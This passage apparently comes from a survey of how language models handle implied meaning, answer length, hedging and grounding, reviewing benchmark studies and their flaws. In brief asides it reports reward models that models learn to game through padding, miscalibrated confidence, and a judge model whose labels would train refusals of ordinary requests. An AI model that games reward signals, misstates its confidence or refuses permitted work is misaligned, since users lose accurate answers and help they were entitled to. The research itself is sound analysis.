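Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so a question that literally reads "have chewing gum?" can mean "do *you* have chewing gum?" About a fifth of the lines were missing a pronoun, and the task was to name the right one out of twelve. The formula predicted a ceiling of about 93% accuracy. A simple rule that copied the pronoun if the line had one, and otherwise guessed "I", reached 85%. Six models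 with 2 to 14 billion parameters, including three also trained on images, did little better than this rule. In a second task, people had described one of three colour chips so that a partner could pick it out. Models had to estimate the exact colour from the description alone, such as "darkish red", and they also stayed below the predicted ceiling.

The mathematics is sound, but the result is narrower than the title suggests. The limit applies to someone who reads a single utterance without the lines before it, and language models normally get those lines. In Grice's petrol exchange, a reader who sees only "There is a garage round the corner" can't tell why B mentions it. A transcript that begins with "I am out of petrol" includes the reason. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as context and leave the effect of adding it to future research. Their result is a stronger constraint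 when the relevant context never appears in the text, as with the three colour chips, which both players could see and so had no reason to describe.

They also compare their result with one from 2021, in which Merrill and other colleagues proved that in some languages where meaning depends on context, even a perfect learner with unlimited text could not always tell whether two expressions mean the same thing. The two results don't conflict, because the 2022 theorem assumes that each sentence is true in the same worlds wherever it occurs. "I have a cat" nearly meets that condition if one knows who is speaking, but "have chewing gum?" does not.

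## How well models work out what a speaker implies

If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the answer means no. The rules of English alone don't give the hearer that meaning. The hearer also has to assume that the remark is relevant and know that gloves prevent fingerprints. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan et al., 2022) opens with this example and tests language models on 600 similar exchanges. Such implications are among the easiest to work out, because the speaker is cooperating and wants the hearer to understand.

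### Answers that mean yes or no

Ruis and colleagues tested each model on short exchanges, each written in two versions with opposite endings. In one example, Esther invites Juan to a party, Juan replies "I have to work", and the text ends with either "which means no" or "which means yes". A model passed if it assigned a higher probability to the version with the right ending. They couldn't see GPT-4's probabilities, so they used its written answer instead. People averaged 86.2% on the same exchanges, and guessing would give 50%.

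Models with only pretraining scored between 51% and 61%. Five solved examples raised the best of them, GPT-3, to 69%. The models that did well had also been trained on a wide variety of written instructions. GPT-4 scored 82%, and 86.5% when the examples showed it how to reason step by step. The best evidence that instruction training mattered comes from two Cohere models that differ only in that training. Given five examples, the model without it scored 65% and the model with it scored 75%.

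The models learned little about implicature from the examples. Cohere's better model rose from 60% to 73% after a single example, and did just as well when the examples had random answers, so it was probably learning the format of the task. Some of the low scores without examples may reflect confusion about the format.

Both people and models did better at inferring "not all" from "some" than at recognising "I've gotta get up early" as a refusal of a nightcap, which requires knowing that late nights make early mornings harder. A few items had debatable answers. In one, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it." The official answer is yes. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got this wrong in all six wordings of the task, but a traveller with a train to catch might also reasonably take the reply as a no.

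### Stories, and a test that GPT-4 won

Jennifer Hu and colleagues published a broader comparison in 2023, using short stories about irony, metaphor, humour, deceit, indirect requests and flouted maxims, along with a task about whether sentences fit together. In one story, reprinted in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025), a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in her entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The options for what the teacher means are that the exam is unfair, that the pencils need sharpening, that the pupil is smart, and that she is not very clever. Each wrong option reflects a particular kind of mistake, so Hu and colleagues could compare how people and models went wrong as well as how often. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), who reused the stories in *PILAPS*, report that the models of the time were furthest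 behind people on humour, irony and flouted maxims.

Bojić, Kovačević and Čabarkapa (2025) found in *Does GPT-4 surpass human performance in linguistic pragmatics?* that GPT-4 scored higher than all 147 human participants. The model, tested in 2023, averaged 4.80 out of 5, and the best person scored 4.55. A group of 71 mostly Serbian students averaged 2.80, and 76 Americans averaged 2.34.

Participants read twenty invented dialogues and said how they interpreted each one. Sixteen contained a broken maxim (the authors use "violate" and "flout" interchangeably), and four relied on a word such as "but", which implies a contrast wherever it occurs. Nobody told the participants this. Two of the authors graded the answers and the third settled disagreements. An answer could get a 5 only if it identified what had caused the trouble in the conversation. The authors observe that GPT-3, which averaged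 3.25, often skipped this step and went straight to what the remark implied. But hearers normally do the same. GPT-4 also saw all the dialogues in one session, and the authors noticed that the newer models' answers often improved along the way, though people could spot the pattern too. The study shows that GPT-4 was better at explaining implied meanings than people who had little reason to explain them, but it is weak evidence that those people had missed the meanings.

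### Newer models and television dialogue

In November 2026, Cao and colleagues tested eight models on 165 of Hu's stories and on the 718 exchanges from which Ruis and colleagues had drawn theirs. They added 60 items from the American sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, and adapted or collected a matching set in Chinese. Ten native speakers of each language answered the sitcom items. The researchers turned off or minimized reasoning in models that could reason before answering.

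Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97% on the English stories. On the yes-or-no exchanges it scored 86%, about the same as the people in the study by Ruis and colleagues. The sitcom items cover the three categories in which Hu's models had been weakest:

| English items | Gemini 3.5 Flash, stories | Gemini 3.5 Flash, sitcom | DeepSeek V4 Flash, stories | DeepSeek V4 Flash, sitcom | Native speakers, sitcom |
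|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 100% | 78% | 93% | 62% | 66% |
| Irony | 97% | 95% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Flouted maxims | 98% | 87% | 85% | 65% | 79% |

Gemini beat the native speakers in all three English categories and in two of the three Chinese ones, and trailed them by one point in the third. Each category has only about twenty sitcom items, so small leads mean little. The humour result is also hard to interpret because the right answer is the punchline from the script. The researchers shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names, but a model that had memorized the script might still recognize the line. Memorization should help less with irony and maxims, because the researchers wrote new answers for those items. Gemini led the English speakers by eight to ten points in both categories.

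The other models' results are less encouraging. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, chose the right interpretation for 48% of the ironic remarks in the English sitcom dialogue. Averaged over the three categories, every model did worse on sitcom dialogue than on stories. When the models made mistakes, they were also more likely than people to have taken the remark literally. On Chinese irony, 76% of the models' errors were literal readings, compared with 15% of the native speakers' errors. Cao and colleagues suggest that models choose literal options because those options share so many words with the remark.

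### When prior knowledge passes for inference

A model can choose the right reading without inferring anything if the reading is likely to be true anyway. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested for this with 271 implicatures of four kinds:

- 46 scalar implicatures, in which "some" suggests "not all", from recorded telephone calls.
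- 31 discourse implicatures from newspaper articles, where the reader has to supply a connection between sentences.
- 144 synthetic conversational implicatures, which are two-line exchanges mostly like those about the gloves and the party.
- 50 naturally occurring conversational implicatures, also from telephone calls. One caller says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family plays golf near home.

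The researchers showed each model the conversation and the implied belief, and asked whether the belief was true or false. On scalar implicatures, Gemma 3 27B matched people's perfect score. On discourse implicatures, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.94 and people 0.90. Conversational implicatures were harder. When only the largest and most recent model of each family is counted, the best score on synthetic cases was 0.81, by GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on, compared with 0.91 for people. The best score on natural cases was 0.60, by Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.78 for people.

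The researchers then removed the conversation and asked only about the belief. Llama 3.3 70B now got every scalar item right. For example, it answered that some places, but not all, tax people heavily, even though no speaker had said "some places".

| | Synthetic, with conversation | Synthetic, without | Natural, with conversation | Natural, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.91 | not tested | 0.78 | not tested |
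| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Llama's leading score of 0.60 is lower than the score it got without seeing the conversation. The right answer in this part of the test is always "true", so a model that tends to answer "true" gets a high score. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, called 92% of the natural beliefs true with no evidence, though nobody could know, for example, that an unidentified family plays golf near home. The smallest Qwen 3 model, without reasoning, always chose "false" and scored zero on everything.

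GPT-5.4 shows the best evidence of inference in the table, even though its score on natural cases is low. Its score rose by 0.36 on synthetic cases and 0.24 on natural ones when it was given the conversation. Its low total may reflect a higher threshold for calling something true. Such caution would lower a model's score but not necessarily a person's, because people rated how likely each belief was on a seven-point scale, and an item counted as recognized if they rated it above their own average. The study shows convincingly that a high score need not come from inference, but the gap between 0.60 and 0.78 is a poor measure of how far models are behind people.

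### When the speaker takes it back

To test cancellation, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues added a line to each item that weakened the implied belief. For example, the golf caller then says, "Unfortunately the house is taking up time." A model passed if it then assigned the belief a lower probability. On the natural cases, people scored 0.92, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning scored 0.84, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 0.36.

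GPT-5.4's score is misleading. The researchers couldn't see its probabilities, so they estimated them from ten sampled answers. If all ten were already "false", the estimate could not fall, and the model failed the item. GPT-5.4 had accepted 22 of the 50 natural implicatures, and the estimate fell for 17 of those (77%). It fell for only one of the 28 that GPT-5.4 had not accepted. The same calculation gives 36 of 39 (92%) for people and 20 of 21 (95%) for Qwen 3 32B. The models therefore seem to have most of their difficulty accepting the implicature in the first place. Once they have accepted one, the better models usually notice when the speaker withdraws it.

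An outright denial, such as "I don't mean to imply that...", helped only partly. GPT-5.4 with reasoning rose to 0.50 on the natural cases and Qwen 3 32B to 0.88. The researchers also tested follow-up lines that supported the belief and others that were irrelevant to it, and concluded that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. That comparison is uneven because, to pass with an irrelevant line, a model only had to stay on the same side of true or false. With a supporting line, it had to raise the probability, which is impossible if the probability is already at its maximum.

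### The same question in different situations

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps the words of a question the same and changes only the situation, which makes a model's answering habits less useful. "Have you done your homework?" is a scolding when a stern father says it to his daughter while she is playing a video game. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she implies that she hasn't done hers. For each situation, a model must choose among five readings, and the wrong ones would fit the same question in other situations.

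Arai and Ren used GPT-4o to write most of their test material. Given a question and a purpose, such as scolding or apologizing, it generated a situation and the speaker's implied meaning. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four out of five people chose the same reading, and used that reading as the right answer even when it differed from GPT-4o's. From the resulting 819 items, they picked 400 hard ones. On these, OpenAI's o3 scored highest among the models, at 0.67. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65, GPT-5 and GPT-4o both scored 0.62, and people averaged 0.88.

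The selection of items widens this gap in two ways. Arai and Ren chose hard items partly because models had disagreed with people about them, which lowers the models' scores. If the human average comes from the same people who approved the items, it could hardly fall below 0.80, because at least four in five of them had to agree. On the full set, GPT-4o chose the human reading 82% of the time.

Arai and Ren conclude that models can write situations that carry an implied meaning but often fail to recover such a meaning when they interpret a situation. Their figures only partly support this. In ordinary samples, people recovered GPT-4o's intended meaning 81% of the time, and GPT-4o scored 82% as an interpreter. On the hard items, people agreed with GPT-4o's intended meaning only 27% of the time, so GPT-4o had often failed at writing these items as well as at interpreting them. In a separate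 comparison, raters found GPT-4o's situations about as sensible as people's and more often novel, but people's situations conveyed the intended meaning more reliably.

The models' errors are more informative than their total scores. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the meaning "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, looking sheepish, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to lower the volume, while a model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

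Models tended to infer too little from the sitcom items, but here they inferred too much, treating a detail like "confidently" or "sheepish" as the key to the remark. In Wilson and Sperber's account, a listener stops at the first interpretation that makes the remark relevant enough. Models don't seem to stop there reliably, and they can look too literal or too subtle depending on which wrong answers the researchers offer.

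### Does it help to tell a model about the maxims?

Sato and colleagues put a short summary of Grice's theory into the prompt and told the model to reason along those lines. They used 520 of the story items, leaving out those on humour and coherence. The summary raised accuracy by 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points, depending on the model, over the better of two ordinary prompts, one of which already asked for step-by-step reasoning. A summary of relevance theory also helped most models, though usually a little less. With either summary, GPT-4o scored higher than people had. Naming a theory without summarising it added about one to three points in the larger models.

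To test whether any learned-sounding instruction would help, Sato and colleagues also told models to reason according to graph theory or computational complexity. Other prompts used made-up theories, such as "Distance Primacy Pragmatics", in which the meaning of a remark depends mainly on how far apart the speakers are standing. None of these prompts did better than the full summaries, but giving only the name of the distance theory often helped more than giving only the name of a real one. A summary of Grice might also help simply because it includes the hint that speakers often mean something other than what they say. That hint is useful in a test where the literal answer is usually wrong, and the controls don't rule out this explanation. A prompt containing only the hint would show how much the rest of the theory contributes.

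Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, went further and made a program follow Grice's reasoning. One of their stories is about a talent show. Asked how Alex's performance went, Betsy replies "Alex sang a song", which is so little information that the performance was probably dull. The program uses a language model at each of four steps:

1. It checks the remark against each maxim and lists those that the remark seems to break. (Tsvilodub and colleagues call all of these "violated", whether or not the speaker means the hearer to notice.)
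2. It picks the breach *a* for which log(*P*(*a* | *u*) / *P*(*a*)) is highest, where *u* is the remark. This favours a breach that the remark makes much more probable than it would otherwise be.
3. It proposes four readings that would explain why the speaker broke that maxim.
4. It matches each reading to one of the answer options and chooses the option with the most matches.

Across three language models and two sets of stories, the program's odds of choosing the right answer were about 2.1 times those of the same models when asked directly. But most of that gain didn't depend on Grice's maxims. When Tsvilodub and colleagues removed the maxims, so that the program only proposed readings and matched them to options, its odds were still about 1.75 times those of the models asked directly. With nonsense maxims, such as a requirement that Betsy's answer be relevant to building a house, they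 were about 1.7 times as high.

The researchers also compared each version with human participants' choices, including the wrong ones, by calculating how probable those choices would be if people answered as the program did. Overall, the Gricean version fitted best, but with GPT-4o it fitted about as well as simply asking the model, and with the small Llama 3.1 8B it fitted about as well as the version without maxims. The first step worked badly when they checked it with GPT-3.5, which flagged almost every maxim as broken, while people flagged far fewer. The third step worked well, since people found the proposed readings about as natural as the implied meanings the researchers had written.

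Tsvilodub and colleagues speculate that a program may only need a good source of possible readings and can skip Grice's maxims. That would make it more like the listener in relevance theory. We can infer little from this about human hearers, who may not work like a program built from language models.

Stronger models benefit less from prompts that guide their reasoning. Arai and Ren's most detailed prompt asked models to consider the plain question first, then the situation, then the speaker's intention. Prompts of this kind raised the small GPT-5 Nano's score from 41% to 73% on their full set, but hardly changed the scores of larger models. Cao and colleagues found that asking a model to think about the speaker's state of mind helped DeepSeek V4 Flash and the larger Llama models, but slightly lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's score. General step-by-step reasoning increased the share of errors in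 which models took the speaker literally.

### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

Multiple-choice tests let researchers compare hundreds of answers with little effort and see which wrong answer a model chooses most often. But they also list the implied meaning among the options, whereas the reader of Grice's philosophy reference has to work out unaided that the pupil is no good at philosophy. This objection is less serious than it first appears, because the readings proposed by Tsvilodub's program suggest that models can often come up with implied meanings themselves.

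Many implicatures don't have one right answer, which is a harder problem for tests. Ruis and colleagues give the example of someone who asks to borrow a stapler and hears "Here's the key to my office." The reply implies that the answer is yes, that the stapler is in the office, and that the office is locked. A yes-or-no test would record only the first. Open-ended remarks, such as Grice's joke about the friend at the bank, are even harder to test. Tests leave them out or accept only one reading, so they measure how well models do when people already agree on what is implied.

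Choosing the right reading is also different from acting on it. When Ruis and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3 "Have you seen my phone?", it replied that it had. A cooperative person would have said where the phone was. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) tested models' replies instead of multiple-choice answers, using prompts such as "I don't know how to start this assignment", a statement that works as a request for guidance. People rated the replies as more relevant and of higher quality when the models were given instructions that brought out what the user was implying. In a follow-up experiment, people also preferred these replies more often in direct comparison. The instructions included other guidance too, so the improvement may not come entirely from the implicature. Still, the models could evidently answer indirect requests better than they did by default, which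 a multiple-choice score would not have shown.

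## How much models say, and how confidently

People now read a lot of text written by language models, and they expect of it what they expect of each other. They expect an answer to be about as long as it needs to be, and they expect a speaker who sounds confident to have grounds for that confidence.

### What a cooperative answer contains

A café has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" "No" answers the question completely, but most people would also mention the iced coffee, and hardly anyone would mention the wine. Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) used cases like this in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* to study what people add to a yes-or-no answer. They argue that a cooperative speaker considers the decision behind the question, which here is what to drink.

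Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins make this precise in *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, using a relative of the RSA model. The speaker picks the answer that most improves the expected result of the questioner's next action. To use invented numbers, suppose iced coffee is worth 60 to the customer, soda 30, wine 5, and trying another café 20. If she hears only "no" and leaves, she gets 20. If the barista mentions the iced coffee, she orders it and gets 60. If he also lists the soda and the wine, she still gets 60, but the answer is longer. Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that she can't stand coffee. Mentioning the wine still gains her nothing, but mentioning the soda gains her 10 points a quarter of the time, or 2.5 on average, which may or may not be worth the extra words.

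People's answers fit this account. In one experiment, about 120 people imagined that they had some bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag and a carpet, and that someone asked them for a blanket, or they read similar stories. The sleeping bag is the best substitute if the blanket is for a sleepover, and the bubble wrap is best if it is for packing a mirror. People changed their suggestions to suit the purpose. GPT-3 mostly listed everything:

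| | Offered only the best substitute | Listed every option | Offered nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3, no example | 6% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-3, reasoning explained | 28% | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-3, example answer | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3, example answer and reasoning | 45% | 9% | 0% |

Most of the other answers people gave included a reasonable second choice. GPT-3 could evidently pick out the best substitute once an example showed it that one was enough. The comparison was a little unfair, because people had to type every word, while extra words take a model no effort. The results are also old, since GPT-3 predates ChatGPT. A later model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how much each substitute would please the questioner, and its ratings closely matched people's (*R*² of 0.92 and 0.87 in two sets of stories). So it had the knowledge that a good answer requires, though the ratings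 don't show whether it would use that knowledge when answering.

Newer models still often say more than they need to. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that call for a very short reply, and counted how many characters each model wrote beyond the shortest sufficient one. Asked "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered only "Jupiter". DeepSeek-V3.2 added the planet's diameter, mass and composition, a storm that has raged for at least 400 years, and a summary. Each model's overall score was the average of its median excess on three kinds of prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest score, at 23 characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2. On factual questions, though, GPT-5 did best, with a median excess of 8.5 characters.

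This method works better for simple factual questions, such as those about planets, than for questions where extra information would help. If a customer asks for iced tea and the shortest sufficient answer is "No", the method counts "but we do have iced coffee" as excess, although it is the most useful part of the reply. Borisov and colleagues avoided most such cases by choosing questions with a single short answer, so their scores don't measure how well models choose what to add when an addition would help.

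### Descriptions with too much detail and too little

A speaker can break both maxims of Quantity at once by giving plenty of information but not the piece the hearer needs. Ma, Ding and colleagues found this in models that take in both images and text (*Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, 2025). The researchers marked one object in each of 1,485 photographs and asked the models for a description that would let someone else find it. Human judges then looked at the unmarked photograph and clicked on the object they thought the description meant. If the description picked out a single object, the judges also marked which words had helped.

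| | Judges found the object | Found it among others of its kind | Unhelpful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, speaking | 92% | 92% | 9% |
| People, writing | 89% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 48% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, told to be brief | 52% | 37% | 53% |

GPT-4o was the best of the models tested. Its descriptions worked 83% of the time when the photograph contained only one object of the relevant kind, so it could usually identify the object. It had trouble distinguishing an object from others of the same kind. In a photograph of a parade, one person wrote "The fire truck farthest from the camera." A model wrote that the truck was a large vehicle with a ladder, typically used by firefighters for rescue operations, which describes fire trucks in general and doesn't help a reader choose between them. Telling models to be brief often removed useful words along with the useless ones, and produced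 "Red fire truck" and, from another model, "Ambulance".

If there are two red fire trucks, the description "red fire truck" says too little to identify one of them. That is a breach of Quantity, since the description may be perfectly true and clear, but Ma and colleagues class the failure to identify an object as a breach of Quality and Manner. Unhelpful details can mislead as well as waste time. A hearer told to look for the truck with the white roof will naturally assume that the other trucks have roofs of a different colour.

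In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues drew pairs of objects so that "the left one", "the smaller one", "the lighter one" and "the square one" all identified the target. People were more likely to choose a feature the more it stood out, and they favored position. How much a feature stood out had much less effect on three versions of LLaVA, an openly available model. People picked from a list, while the researchers measured the models' probabilities, so the result shows a difference in preferences more than in what each would say unprompted.

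Models can learn to give shorter descriptions without making them less effective. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a model on predictions of where a listener's eyes would move in the picture as each word arrived. The method rewards a description for leading a simulated listener to the right object, which ordinary preference training does not do. The model's descriptions shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0, and human listeners' success rose from 75.2% to 80.0%.

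### How raters' preferences lengthen answers

Preference training often relies on a reward model, a separate program that learns to predict raters' choices. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Reward models commonly treat the chance of one answer beating another as 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the difference between their scores, so the reward model learns to score the longer answer about 0.2 higher. A rater would hardly notice this preference, but training pushes the language model toward whatever raises the score, and adding a paragraph raises it more reliably than trying to find a better argument.

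*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) brings together research showing that longer answers are over-represented among those that raters chose, and that preference training can greatly amplify a slight bias toward length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to reducing several qualities of an answer to one number, with imperfect weights.

Some of the preference for length is justified, so developers can't simply remove it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a thorough explanation with evidence deserves a higher rating than a vague one, and is usually longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which two methods of correcting for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

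Some newer reward models have the opposite fault and penalize long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics problems. For each problem they generated a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a right one (171 words), then had a model pad the right one to about 477 words. Padding shouldn't change whether a reward model prefers the right answer. An older reward model did no better than chance when neither answer was padded, and preferred the right answer much more often once it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the bias toward length, chose the right answer less often when it was padded. So the old complaint that training rewards long answers is now only partly true of reward models, though it helps explain why language models began to write them.

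### Confidence and evidence

Someone who says the train leaves at nine, based only on a vague memory, breaks Grice's maxim about adequate evidence even if the train does leave at nine. Saying "I think it leaves at nine" would not break the maxim. Such phrases have fairly definite meanings. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) draws on a review of earlier research that lists the average probabilities people attach to 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". We can therefore judge whether a model uses "probably" accurately by how often the things it calls probable turn out to be true.

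Models often express the wrong level of confidence or leave out information that users need. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models that gave step-by-step explanations reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of the explanation. Other research found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious, which is when an accurate sense of the risk matters most.

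Reward models can also train language models to sound too confident. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. A reward model should rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five models they tested scored plain wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones, and hedging the right answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues then removed the component of the models' internal calculations that responded to hedging. After that, each model tended to score the plain answer higher on questions it could get right and the hedged answer higher on questions it got wrong. The reward models apparently contained some information about their own reliability, which their bias against hedging had masked.

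Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tried to measure how far a text's rhetorical force exceeds its support. He compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. His measure uses three counts, each divided by the number of sentences:

- ρ counts rhetorical devices, such as groups of three parallel phrases and rhetorical questions.
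- ε_g counts genuine signs of how well supported a claim is, such as "probably", "may" or "judging by the biopsy results".
- ε_p counts what he calls performed hesitancy, which sounds cautious without identifying any doubt. An example is the remark that a relationship is "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers".

The score, which he calls form-meaning divergence, is

δ = ρ × ε_p / (ε_g + 1).

A 100-sentence essay with 20 rhetorical devices, 10 empty hedges and 25 genuine hedges would score 0.2 × 0.1 / 1.25 = 0.016, close to the models' average.

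| Average | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, δ | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence, ε_p | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers per sentence, ε_g | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Three-part phrases per essay | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions per essay | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |

Bakhshi's conclusion that the models' rhetorical weight exceeds their evidence is broader than the table supports. Models used about three more three-part phrases per essay than experts but about three fewer rhetorical questions, so there is little sign that they used more rhetoric overall. They also used twice as many empty hedges, which is enough to explain most of the difference in the score.

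The formula also misses overconfidence. Bakhshi's example of an overblown claim begins "Without question" and says that sleep deprivation "destroys" the brain's capacity to retain what it has learned. The claim contains no performed hesitancy, so ε_p is zero, and an essay made up entirely of such sentences would score zero. The formula counts "certainly" as a genuine marker, which lowers the score, whether or not the writer has reason to be certain.

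The finding about empty hedges is more solid, but the models, unlike the human writers, were told to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced the empty hedging. It could just as well have increased it, since a model with nothing to be unsure about still had to say something about uncertainty. The same instruction may explain why 24% of the models' essays ended by leaving the question open, compared with 3% of the experts'. He also used a language model for the counting, without formally checking it against human coders.

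### What readers infer from a caveat

A model can easily add the empty hedges Bakhshi describes and still omit useful ones, a fault that reward models may encourage by scoring hedged answers lower. For example, it can state a doubtful date as certain and then add that history is complex. Either fault misleads readers who interpret the model as they would a person.

Suppose someone asks a station clerk whether a train runs on Sundays, and there is a 10% chance of a problem that Sunday. The clerk says "but do check before you travel" nine times out of ten when she knows of a problem, and one time out of ten when she doesn't. A passenger who hears the caveat should then put the chance of a problem at

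0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

If she leaves it out, the chance falls to about 1%. Her silence is informative because she would normally have spoken up.

Now suppose a model adds the caveat to every answer about trains. The real chance of a problem is still 10%, but a passenger who interprets the caveat as they would the clerk's will think it is 50%. If the model never adds the caveat, the same passenger will think the chance is 1%. Regular users may learn to ignore a caveat that always appears, but then they will also ignore it when there is a reason for it.

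Some evidence suggests that people respond to such wording. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people's reliance on an AI system depended on how confident it appeared. These experiments show that wording affects trust, but not that readers infer a particular problem from a particular caveat. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models should partly imitate how people express uncertainty. That would help only if models also imitated when people express it, since a caveat is useful only if the speaker leaves it out when there is nothing to warn about.

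### Are benevolence and transparency conversational maxims?

Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, proposed six maxims for conversations between people and AI systems. They kept Grice's four groups, with Relation under the name of relevance, and made them more specific. Relevance, for example, now asks a speaker to address the other person's statements helpfully, which they take to include asking for clarification when those statements are unclear. They then added two maxims of their own:

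- **Benevolence**: a response should not be insensitive, rude or harmful, and should not engage with or endorse harmful requests.
- **Transparency**: a response should recognise the limits of what the speaker knows and can do, and be open about what the speaker is unwilling to discuss.

Their case for transparency rests partly on how developers train models. When Google was training its LaMDA model, raters often marked it down for answering "I don't know" to a question about its favourite island, though that was the accurate answer.

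The rule against helping with harmful requests is a norm of conduct. Two burglars planning a break-in can cooperate fully in Grice's sense by being truthful, relevant, clear and exactly as informative as their plan requires. The objection is to the break-in itself. A model that refuses to help them opts out of the conversation's purpose, which may well be right but isn't a better way to pursue that purpose.

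Rudeness is less clear-cut. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) also adds social norms to Grice's four groups, and describes "Be polite" as an addition that Grice himself proposed. Grice did mention it, but as one of the social maxims that people observe alongside the conversational ones. He allowed that social maxims may produce implicatures too. For instance, a friend who suddenly turns formal may be conveying that she is offended. So politeness affects what people communicate, even though its purpose is not to help them exchange information more effectively.

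Transparency is part of conversation, but Grice's maxims already cover most of it. Admitting that one doesn't know follows from Quality, and Grice's example of openly declining to discuss something is "my lips are sealed". People rarely need to tell each other that they can remember yesterday's conversation or make a phone call, because both sides assume it. A user may assume the same of a model that can't, so the model has to say more about its abilities than a person would. It can also say too much, and Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that phrases such as "As an AI language model" frustrate people who want a straight answer.

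Models that judge other models' answers can also confuse harmful conduct with poor conversation. Miehling and colleagues had three open models label 1,000 conversations for breaches of their maxims, and labelled 50 of these by hand for comparison. In one conversation, a user asks which wires to cut to "mess with" a car's engine, and the assistant explains. Llama 3 70B marked the explanation as off topic because the assistant should not help someone damage a car, although the explanation did answer the question. The model's accuracy in labelling the other maxims was also lowest in conversations where it identified an assistant going along with a harmful request. Using such labels to train a model for relevance would partly train it to refuse.

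## How often models check that they have understood

Some overlong answers come from uncertainty about the request. A user who asks for "help with my report" may want an outline, a draft or a proofread, and a model can supply a little of each or ask which one the user wants. Asking is a grounding act, but people often reach understanding without it, so we need to know what else counts as evidence of understanding before counting how often models ask.

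### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Schaefer divide every contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the partner accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The contribution is complete only when both believe that the partner has understood well enough for their purpose. In one of their recordings, a man wants to know how much time off someone called Norman gets:

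| Words | What the speaker does with them |
|---|---|
| "is it . how much does Norman get off" | The questioner presents his question, after abandoning a false start |
| "pardon" | His partner begins the acceptance phase by showing that he noticed the question but didn't hear it |
| "how much does Norman get off" | The questioner presents it again |
| "oh" | His partner claims to understand now |
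| "only Friday and Monday" | His partner starts to answer, which shows what he took the question to mean |
| "m" | The questioner acknowledges the answer and, by not objecting, confirms that his partner understood the question |

The answer is better evidence of understanding than the "oh". If the partner had said "about six hundred pounds a month", he would have shown that he thought the question was about pay, and the two would have needed several more turns to sort it out. They can't tell that the question was understood until the answer has passed without objection.

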